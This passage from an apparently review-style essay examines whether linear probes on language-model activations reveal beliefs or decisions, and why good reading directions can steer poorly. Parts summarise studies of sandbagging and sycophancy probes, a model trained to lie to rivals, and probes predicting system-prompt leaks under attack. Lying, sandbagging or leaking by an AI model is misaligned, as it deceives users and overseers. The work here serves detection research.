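*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a case in which steering left accuracy unchanged. When a user challenges a model's answer, the model sometimes gives up a right answer and sometimes corrects a wrong one. Steering Qwen3-4B with the mean difference between right answers it had kept and right answers it had given up cut the rate of giving up right answers from 6.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut the rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Two other directions, meant to separate good changes from bad ones, gave the same trade-off. The steering controlled whether the model changed its answer, regardless of whether the change was an improvement.

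These are all small models, but the same problem appears in larger ones. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions to maths problems in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They tested the same intervention on five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, using two tasks. It flipped 4 to 93 per cent of the wrong signs, depending on the model and task, although the point in the network where the sign emerged was about equally clear throughout.

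The 93 per cent figure comes from Llama 3.3 70B, where removing a single direction for the sign turned 13 of 14 wrong minus signs into plus signs. When Agarwal and colleagues ran the same intervention on correct solutions, it left all 72 correct plus signs alone but changed correct minus signs. The intervention gives excellent control over which sign the model writes, but it corrects errors only if something else first identifies the wrong minus signs. In this experiment, the researchers already knew where each error was.

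### Reading and steering correct reasoning

Most reasoning errors, unlike sign errors, have no obvious opposite. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents being on the right track, in a setting where a computer can grade every step. They trained a very small transformer, with four layers and 3 million parameters, on a version of the Countdown numbers game. The player combines six given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each at most once. The model writes out every calculation and the numbers that remain, and it can return to an earlier position. It solved 71 per cent of new puzzles.

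Their main measure for single steps is reachability, which is whether the remaining numbers can still make the target without going back. Suppose the target is 425. If only 75 and 500 remain, it is reachable because 500 − 75 = 425. If only 75 and 450 remain, they can make 525, 375, 33,750 or 6, but not 425, so the model has to go back. A second measure is whether the final answer is right.

The paper's example of a dead end is 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 with a target of 425, but these numbers can make 425: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This may be only a slip in the write-up. If the labelling program makes the same mistake, the results on reachability are less reliable, but the results on final answers are not affected.

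Nwadike and colleagues fitted probes at many points in the model and tested them on 16,114 new solutions. From early in the solution, the probes predicted whether the final answer would be right well above chance, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. By then the model has written most of the solution, so the probes are most accurate when steering can change little of it.

They then compared three kinds of push. The first two were the probe's weights and the mean difference between right and wrong solutions. The third was a vector they trained directly, without any readout, to raise the probability of a correct final answer while the model stayed fixed. They chose the settings on separate puzzles and tested each push on 256 new ones, with and without steering.

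No push on the attention heads, where the directions had looked most stable, fixed more than 5 final answers. The mean difference fixed 5 and broke 4, the trained vector fixed 5 and broke 3, and the probe's weights, applied to all 22 heads, fixed 3 and broke 7. If the model had its usual error rate on these puzzles, about 74 of the 256 answers were wrong, so the best pushes fixed about 7 per cent of them. Steering before every calculation changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The effects on the reachability of the next step were also small, with some increases and some decreases.

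The failure of the trained vector is perhaps the most informative result, because it can't be due to a poor readout. Some puzzles need a multiplication where others need a subtraction, and a single fixed push probably can't supply both. The model is tiny, though, and Nwadike and colleagues compared push strengths on only 16 puzzles per setting, which is too few to find the best one reliably. But *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) also reports readable correctness and no dependable gain from steering in six diffusion models for code, which refine a whole text over many rounds instead of writing it from left to right.

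### Tool calls and selective steering

Deciding whether to use a tool is a simpler choice, and steering has corrected more errors here. A tool call is a request in a fixed format to another program, such as a calculator or a search engine. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a "representation-behavior gap" in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A probe at layer 18 distinguished requests that need a tool from those that don't with an AUROC of 0.9996. The reported rates of tool calls correspond to 96 requests of each kind. Qwen called a tool for 11 of the requests that needed one and 14 of those that didn't, so its calls didn't indicate whether a tool was needed.

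Their method first uses a classifier to sort the request into one of four domains: mathematics, code, search or translation. It then combines the mean difference for that domain with a general one into a single vector $v$. A probe estimates the probability $p$ that the request needs a tool, and this determines the sign of the push:

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } p > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } p < 1-\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

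Here $\tau$ is a confidence threshold above 0.5 and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The method pushes towards a tool call when the probe predicts with high confidence that the request needs one, pushes away when it predicts with high confidence that the request doesn't, and otherwise does nothing. Wang and colleagues call $g$ the gate.

| Condition | Needed tool calls made | Needless tool calls made |
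|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 of 96 | 14 of 96 |
| Random direction | 10 of 96 | 8 of 96 |
| Push without the gate | 35 of 96 | 48 of 96 |
| Push with the gate | 34 of 96 | 5 of 96 |

Without the gate, the push added 24 needed calls and 34 needless ones, so it made the model's decisions slightly worse overall. The gate kept nearly all the needed calls and removed most of the needless ones. The vector changed how likely a tool call was, while the probe supplied the information about when to make one. The model still missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, even though the probe almost never ranked a request wrongly. Of the 34 it made, only 27 also had a valid format, tool name and arguments.

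Steering also failed completely on the smallest Qwen model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and never produced a tool call. A probe on that model still scored 0.9994, so these probes may recognise the kind of request rather than detect an intention to use a tool. Probes can also read the need for a tool in larger models. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. One was Llama 3.3 70B, whose tool-calling score fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent when it had to reason before acting, while the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.9.

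A gate changes the break-even calculation because steering is applied only to the answers it selects. Suppose that, of the earlier 1,000 answers, a gate selects 160 of the 200 errors and 80 of the 800 right answers. At the best rates of Basu and colleagues, steering would then fix about 38 answers and break about 5, whereas without the gate it would fix 48 and break 49. The error rate among the selected answers is 67 per cent, well above the break-even point.

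This works only if the readout identifies which answers are likely to be wrong. In *Room to Reconsider*, a gate that predicted whether the first answer was right raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by at most 0.4 percentage points and that of Qwen3-8B by at most 1.0. A readout of whether a request needs a tool is more useful, because it also determines what the model should do. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that one average activation vector per tool was enough both to read which tool a request needs and to switch the call to another. But the researcher chooses the new tool, so a successful switch corrects an error only if that choice is right.

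Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tested selective steering on models that could answer directly, call a tool, ask for more information, or decline. They trained a classifier to recognise kinds of error, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined, and applied a different push for each kind. On 548 test cases, this fixed 92 of Qwen 2.5 7B's decisions and broke 13, which is probably the best evidence here that selective steering can correct errors. In three other models, none of 59 random directions of the same size matched the chosen one.

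A net gain can still include many new errors. On Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but the classifier also applied it to 93 decisions that were already correct, and 52 of those became wrong. Steering a model away from a wrong action also doesn't guarantee the right one when there are four to choose from. Qwen3-8B called a tool in 87 cases where it should have declined. Steering changed its choice in 52 of these cases, to declining in 38 and to another wrong action in 14.

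## Does an accurate probe show what the model believes or will do?

When a probe flags an emergency that the model's answer misses, the probe may have detected only the patient's situation, and nothing that the model believes or intends. The mismatch therefore does not show that the model recognised the emergency and failed to act on it. If the probe detected only the situation, it would be unsurprising that pushing the model along the probe's direction fails to correct the answer.

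Take again the patient whose lips have swollen since she started an antibiotic. A probe could succeed on her message because of any of the following:

- Information is present in the input. The activations carry traces of the words "swollen" and "antibiotic".
- The model has computed something from it. Some layer has combined the words into a possible allergic reaction.
- The model uses the result. Without it, the answer would be different.
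- The model has made a decision. Before it writes a word, its activations already settle whether it will send her to hospital.

A high probe score guarantees only that the information is present in the input in some form. Suppose a physician labels 50 messages hazardous and 50 harmless, and an alarming word such as "swollen" or "overdose" appears in 45 of the hazardous messages and 5 of the harmless ones. A probe that detected only these words would have an AUROC of 0.90. The medical knowledge would come from the physician's labels, which the probe used to learn which words matter, and the model would only need to encode the words in each message.

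This probe would also flag many emergencies that the model missed. A correct probe reading alongside a wrong answer from the model is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only if the probe could not have succeeded from the wording alone. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, the probe could have achieved at least some of its accuracy by detecting who wrote each message.

### Two classic tests

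Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this worry before chat models, asking in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether a probe reads a property from a model or simply learns the task itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

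A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the network does almost as well on meaningless labels, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though even they can memorise a good deal.

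*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That seems too strong. If the physician wrote every hazardous message and patients wrote every harmless one, a probe that detected only the author would still be highly selective, because it would do perfectly on the real labels and badly on random ones.

A probe's control has to account for the shortcut that the data allow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce a right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To account for this, the control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position.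 All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

Control tasks don't test whether the model uses what the probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property and observing how the model's behaviour changed. They used a form of concept erasure, which removes from activations the information that lets a linear classifier detect a concept. They fitted a linear probe, removed the part of the activations it read, fitted a new probe on the remainder, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For a probe with a single list of weights, each round is a directional ablation along those weights. Erasure takes many rounds because a concept is often readable along many directions.

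Elazar and colleagues applied erasure to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly when the words were visible to it. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as the erasure did.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
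|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT clearly uses parts of speech. It seems not to use phrase starts at this stage, although a probe can detect them with accuracy well above the 59 per cent expected from guessing. The last row is much weaker evidence than it looks, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-entry vectors does nearly as much damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample.

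Despite this null result, BERT may have used phrase starts in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When they hid the word to be predicted, erasure lowered prediction accuracy by about a percentage point. Erasure also removes only what a linear classifier can find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present without being linearly decodable, so later layers might still recover some of it.

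Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a truth probe. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions falsely, then ranked its SAE features once by how heavily the probe weights them and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 16 in each ranking shared only two features. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent.

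Removing even the features that the model uses did not make its answers more accurate. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true".

### Reading the situation without the action

Predicting a model's next action from its activations is harder than identifying the topic of its prompt. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi compared the two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the opening of an unsafe reply and read the activations at the last token of that opening, before the model continued. Probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model did next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

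The contrast is a little unfair, since the subject area is evident from the text, while the model's next move may depend partly on random sampling. More damaging, probes fitted in one subject area brought no gain in another in five of six pairings. A probe that detected an intention to continue should work in any subject area. Fomin and colleagues also tested a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its original version. The score along that direction never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where Qwen continued an unsafe reply.

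A probe may score well because the text mentions the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). System prompts and written reasoning often mention these behaviours, and filtering out the tokens that do so lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. In models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the probes scored 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. For bias, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. Some of this drop may come from the change of model rather than the missing text, but the filtering results also suggest that the probes rely on the text.

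Another way to test whether a probe reads only the question is to fit it on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly from either its own activations at the end of the question or another model's. The other model's activations worked just as well in mathematics, and for two of the three models tested on factual questions. This could be because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations predicted correctness about 5 per cent better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

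On factual questions, the activations contain information specific to the model, perhaps whether it has found the fact in memory. In mathematics, a probe applied before the model starts working may detect little more than how hard the question is. Steering the model towards "this question is easy" is unlikely to supply a missing step in a calculation. A probe applied later, while the model is working, may detect more.

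### When two labels coincide

Some datasets make it impossible to tell what a probe detects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3 14B with 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed the influence of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. But each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the influence of the source also had to remove the differences between the kinds of reasoning. These data cannot separate format from reasoning, so they don't establish the title's suggestion that the probe detected only format.

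In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls such complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and shows how it can mislead someone looking for lies. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Speaker | True bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
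| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the true bit and the called-for answer are identical. A researcher who fits a probe only on these honest conversations therefore cannot know which of the two it has learned. With rivals the labels are opposites, so for the same probe

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 as a truth detector on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many examples, and it needed labelled lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught lying.

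Testing a probe on more honest conversations does not show whether it detects truth. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under one system prompt, one fitted under that prompt and the other under a different prompt. Both were perfect on honest conversations, but as truth detectors on the same rival conversations, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

Because the prompt states the bit, even a perfect truth probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu checked this with a bit that Gemma had to infer, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. A probe could read the stated bit by layer 4, but probe accuracy on the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is good evidence that the model computed it.

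Even if a model computes whether a statement is true, it may not use the result to choose its answer. In the Gemma model that always lied, pushing activations along the direction of the perfectly accurate truth probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The pushes tried on Gemma may have been too weak, since a larger one changed many answers in Qwen 2.5 14B. Jayabahu also applied the same push to every conversation, so the test can't distinguish the model using the truth from the push biasing it towards one answer.

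Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is right from whether the model judges it right. These usually agree, so Lu collected cases where they don't, such as when a model confidently endorses 14 × 14 = 197 or rejects a correct answer. A probe based on the mean difference between right and wrong answers was built from mathematics questions and tested on film questions, or the reverse. In all eight tests, it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

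Lu chose cases where the model's confident judgement conflicted with the facts, so the results don't show how common such cases are. But they suggest that a better probe would not be enough to correct the model's confident errors. A probe that follows the model's own judgement comes closer to reading its beliefs than one that follows the facts, and it is least useful where those beliefs are wrong, because steering the model towards answers it endorses would presumably leave the errors in place.

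### Probes that pass harder tests

Other probes do seem to read a decision. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted five models' final answers from their activations just before the models began to reason in writing. On three of four tasks, the AUROC was mostly above 0.9. It reached 0.999 for Gemma 2 9B on the task of judging whether statements contained anachronisms.

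A probe that detects only whether a statement is really anachronistic is unlikely to reach that figure. Gemma's final answers were right 87.8 per cent of the time, so even a perfect detector of real anachronisms would mispredict every wrong answer and reach only about 0.88. The probe must have picked up Gemma's answer, or some cue in the statement that consistently misleads Gemma. On logical deduction, where written reasoning often helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88, as one would expect if the models had not yet decided on an answer.

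Cox and colleagues then steered along the probe's direction, which flipped more answers than equally large pushes at right angles to it. But random directions may be too easy a comparison. When Fomin and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with emotion vectors, the effects looked less specific when compared with those of vectors for cats, weather and sports. An early decision can also change. Replacing the models' reasoning about anachronisms with a version containing a mistake flipped more than half of their answers.

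Studies of tool calls have found similar results. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could read whether a model would call a tool even before the model wrote any reasoning, and steering flipped the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of held-out tool pairs.

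*I've Decided to Leak* (2025) describes probes that predict whether a model will reveal its confidential system prompt. They kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on new prompts and new attacks, a kind of transfer that Fomin and colleagues mostly failed to find. The probes might still be measuring how persuasive an attack is. That hardly matters for a warning system, but steering the model along a direction that tracks persuasiveness may not stop the leak.

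In all these cases, the probe's labels come from the model's own later behavior. An expert's labels describe the patient or the sum, so a probe can predict them correctly even if the model hasn't decided anything.

### What a claim about belief should have to pass

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that the reading for "penguins can fly" fits the reading for "penguins cannot fly". It should be uniform, so that one method of reading works across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

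Accuracy alone is not enough to show what a model believes or will do. Levinstein and Herrmann tested published truth probes that scored above 80 per cent on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on negations.

Together with the later experiments, these standards suggest different checks for different claims:

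| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The probe reads more than wording | It works when both classes share vocabulary, format and authors, and it beats a probe on another model's activations |
| The model has computed the information | It works when the prompt implies a fact without stating it |
| The model uses the information | Erasing it changes behaviour more than removing as many random or unrelated directions |
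| The model has decided | It predicts different actions in closely matched situations, and in new ones |
| The model believes it | It passes the checks for computing and use, holds up under negation and on new subjects, and follows the model's judgement where that judgement is wrong |

Beliefs can be false, so a probe that correctly classifies every case the model gets wrong may be predicting the expert's labels rather than detecting the model's belief. For the triage study, a fair test would use pairs of messages by the same writers, such as "my lips have swollen since I took the antibiotic" and "my lips were swollen until I took the antibiotic". If the probe still separated them, the next step would be to erase the information it uses. If that information reflects the model's belief, the model should then miss hazards it now catches.

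Even if every probe passed, some failed corrections would remain unexplained. For example, AxBench's accurate probes steered poorly, and the vector that Nwadike and colleagues trained without any readout also failed.

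## Why can the best direction for reading be a poor direction for steering?

On AxBench, linear probes detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered much less well. Li and colleagues also found that the mean difference steered better. Part of the explanation is that a probe's weights both pick up the concept and cancel noise that would make the reading less accurate. When the same weights are used for steering, much of the push can go into the noise-cancelling part rather than the concept.

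### How a probe cancels noise

Suppose a probe has to tell hazardous messages from harmless ones. If $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference between the two classes, their average scores along a direction $w$ lie $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ apart. Messages within a class also differ from each other. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate of the activations varies within a class, and which coordinates vary together. The variance of the scores within a class is then $w^\top \Sigma w$. The classes overlap least when the gap is large compared with this spread, so the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed maximising

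$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}.$$

Making $w$ twice as long changes nothing here, so one can hold the gap at 1 and look for the smallest spread. At the minimum, no small change to $w$ that keeps the gap at 1 can reduce the spread any further. This is true only if $\Sigma w$ points along $\Delta\mu$, which gives

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

If the activations in both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than projection onto the Fisher discriminant direction. Researchers more often fit probes by logistic regression, which approaches the same direction given enough data from such classes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression uses every training activation, while the mean difference depends only on the two class averages.

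A case with two coordinates shows what the inverse covariance does. Let the mean difference be (1, 0), let both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and let their correlation be 0.9. Only the first coordinate carries the concept. The second is pure noise, but it is nearly the same noise that disturbs the first. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto (1,\ -0.9).$$

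A harmless message at (1.5, 1.5) looks more hazardous than a hazardous one at (1, 0) if only the first coordinate is used. The probe subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, which gives 0.15 for the harmless message and 1 for the hazardous one, the right order. In the same way, a person can weigh a cat by standing on the scales with it and subtracting their own weight, which has nothing to do with the cat's. Over all messages, the subtraction raises the AUROC from about 0.76 to 0.95.

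The same direction works less well for steering. A push of length 1 along the probe adds (0.74, −0.67). It moves the concept coordinate by only 0.74, whereas a push of the same length along the mean difference would move it by 1. It also changes the other coordinate by −0.67, although that coordinate doesn't differ between the classes. The probe's score rises by 1.35 for the push along the probe and by 1.00 for the push along the mean difference, so anyone who judged the pushes by that score would choose the wrong one.

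Brain researchers have the same problem when they interpret classifiers. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, which predicted people's reaction times from infrared measurements of the brain, warns that channels with correlated noise can receive strong weights because they help "clean" other channels. A common remedy, from Stefan Haufe and colleagues, is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data, as *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* does for electrical recordings. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.9) by $\Sigma$ gives (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference again.

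The example assumes that the model's behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, which may not be true. The model's later layers face the same noise as the probe, so they might also subtract the second coordinate. If they used the weights (1, −0.9), a push along the probe would change behaviour more than any other push of the same length. The mathematics shows only that the best directions for reading and steering can differ, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do in a real model.

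### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between the two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the number $\lambda$ sets how far to ignore the covariance. At zero the formula gives the Fisher discriminant, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate case $\tau$ is 1, and the family looks like this:

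| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC | Concept moved by a push of length 1 | Other coordinate moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.74 | −0.67 |
| $\tau$ | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 | −0.41 |
| $10\tau$ | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0 |

In a real model, a probe works best on new examples with some regularisation (a moderate $\lambda$), because there are too few training examples to accurately estimate a covariance matrix with thousands of rows.

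Sadeghi and Becker tested this family on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B with two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the probe classified answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false, and the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the steering effect was the change in the odds of a positive word after part of a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

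A push of a given length can disturb the model more in one direction than in another, so for a fair comparison the researchers matched directions by side effect rather than by strength. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They strengthened the push in each direction until this divergence reached the same small value.

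In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes lay near $\tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The best steering directions lay between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, closer to the mean difference. A test at ten depths in each model gave the same order in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness. In 55 combinations, the best ranges for probing and steering did not overlap.

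The cost of using a good probe for steering varied a good deal. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at $\tau$ as a share of the effect of the mean difference:

| Model | Truthfulness | Truthfulness, matched texts | Sentiment | Sentiment, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 29% | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25% | 19% | 79% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 130% | 100% | 54% |

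For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the mean difference. In the initial sentiment results, by contrast, the best probes, which lay at $3\tau$ in two of the models, steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions in between steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the mean difference.

However, the probes for sentiment had read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The matched texts also produced an exception for truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction at $\tau$ now steered better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost two-thirds of its effect. Even there, the best steering directions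 lay between $3\tau$ and $10\tau$, beyond the best probes. So it seems fairly safe to say that steering works best somewhat closer to the mean difference than probing does, but the mean difference itself is not always the better choice.

A simple calculation accounts for much of this. If a push affects behaviour only through its component along the mean difference, the effect should be proportional to the push's strength times its cosine with the mean difference. In the two-coordinate case that cosine is 0.74. In the real models it was only 0.25 to 0.46 for the probe directions, and the limit on side effects let these pushes be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations, but it predicted the size of the effect less well. For truthfulness, it predicted 38 per cent in Llama and 33 per cent in Gemma, while the measured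 figures were 21 and 64 per cent.

Gemma also shows that a direction can be useful for steering but very poor for reading. Its mean-difference direction had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering along it changed both. A researcher who selected directions by AUROC would have rejected it.

These results weaken the evidence from failed experiments that pushed only along a probe's weights. Jayabahu pushed a lying Gemma model along a perfectly accurate truth probe and failed to make it truthful, perhaps partly because of the choice of direction. But Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in preference, and a model can shift toward the true answer and still choose the false one.

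### Moving a probe to another model

Moving a probe and a push from one model to another shows how they differ. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A, but measures the second in units a tenth of the size, so that (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 10) in B. The second number in a push must then be multiplied by 10, so (0, 1) becomes (0, 10). The second weight in a probe must instead be divided by 10 to give the same score, so (1, −0.9) becomes (1, −0.09).

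Real models differ by more than their units, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's on neutral text. If $M_{A \to B}$ is the map from A to B and $M_{B \to A}$ the map back, the rules are

$$\text{push in B} = M_{A\to B}\,\delta, \qquad \text{probe in B} = M_{B\to A}^{\top}\, w.$$

Probes moved to another model kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of that model's own probe. Mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. The choice of rule for moving them matters, because when Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma by the rule for pushes, the probes kept at most 17 per cent.

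It is less clear that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it. An AUROC close to 1 hardly falls when a probe gets moderately worse. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes did better than the pushes in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment much less well than neutral text, which may have harmed the pushes. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

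Using a probe's weights as a push is odd because the push then depends on the choice of units. In the example with units, this would add (1, −0.9) to the activations in model A. In model B it would add (1, −0.09), which corresponds to (1, −0.009) in A's units. The pushes differ only because of the units, even though the two probes give every message the same score.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how a probe and a push are related at the final layer, where the effect of an activation on the next word is known exactly. There the model has a vector $\gamma$ for each word, and the probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(h \cdot \gamma)$, where $h$ is the activation. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

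$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}}).$$

The difference between the two word vectors is thus a probe for male and female. A good push should raise these log-odds without changing other contrasts, such as that between "king" and "King". Suppose the probe for male and female is (1, 0) and the probe for capital letters is (0.6, 0.8). A push along (1, 0) would also raise the score for capitals by 0.6. A push along (0.8, −0.6) raises the score for female by 0.8 and changes the score for capitals by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A push that changes only one concept must be at right angles to the probes for other concepts, so it usually points in a different direction from that concept's own probe.

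Park and colleagues then defined a causal inner product, which is a way of measuring angles that puts any two concepts at right angles if they can vary freely of each other. Under this measure, the probe and the clean push for a concept point the same way. To estimate it, they assumed that knowing one such concept for a random word in the vocabulary, for instance whether it is French, says nothing about another, such as whether it refers to a man. This leads to a simple recipe:

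$$\text{push} = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \times \text{probe},$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors. They tried it on LLaMA 2 7B with prompts such as "Long live the". As the push towards female grew stronger, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" then dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" over "king" stayed about the same.

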